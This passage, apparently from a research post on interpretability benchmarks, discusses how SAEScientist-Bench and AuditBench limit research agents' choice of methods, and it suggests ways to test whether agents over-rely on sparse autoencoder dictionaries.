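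An agent tuned to do well on *SAEScientist-Bench* would get better at searching SAE dictionaries, but it would never learn when to use another method. For example, given a few labelled texts in Portuguese and other languages, it could compute a difference in means. In AxBench, this method detected concepts and steered slightly better than the best SAE features. *SAEScientist-Bench* gives no credit for it because the benchmark accepts only a feature number as an answer. The benchmark could allow other methods on the same tasks by accepting any direction in the model's activations. The activation and steering scores would need little change, because only the rank score depends on the dictionary.

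*AuditBench* is much more open, because a correct guess counts however the agent arrived at it. But the agent had at most one extra tool at a time, so the results show how useful each tool was, not whether an agent would choose SAEs, steering or automated prompting. Researchers could test the entrenchment hypothesis directly by offering agents all 12 tools at once and counting how often they choose the SAE when automated prompting works better.

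The ten open-ended projects that Bai and colleagues collected may already contain some evidence on agents' choices. The agents received only a broad goal, such as finding the circuits a model uses for sarcasm, and had to plan their own experiments. Their plans and code would show how many used a dictionary and whether they tried anything simpler first.
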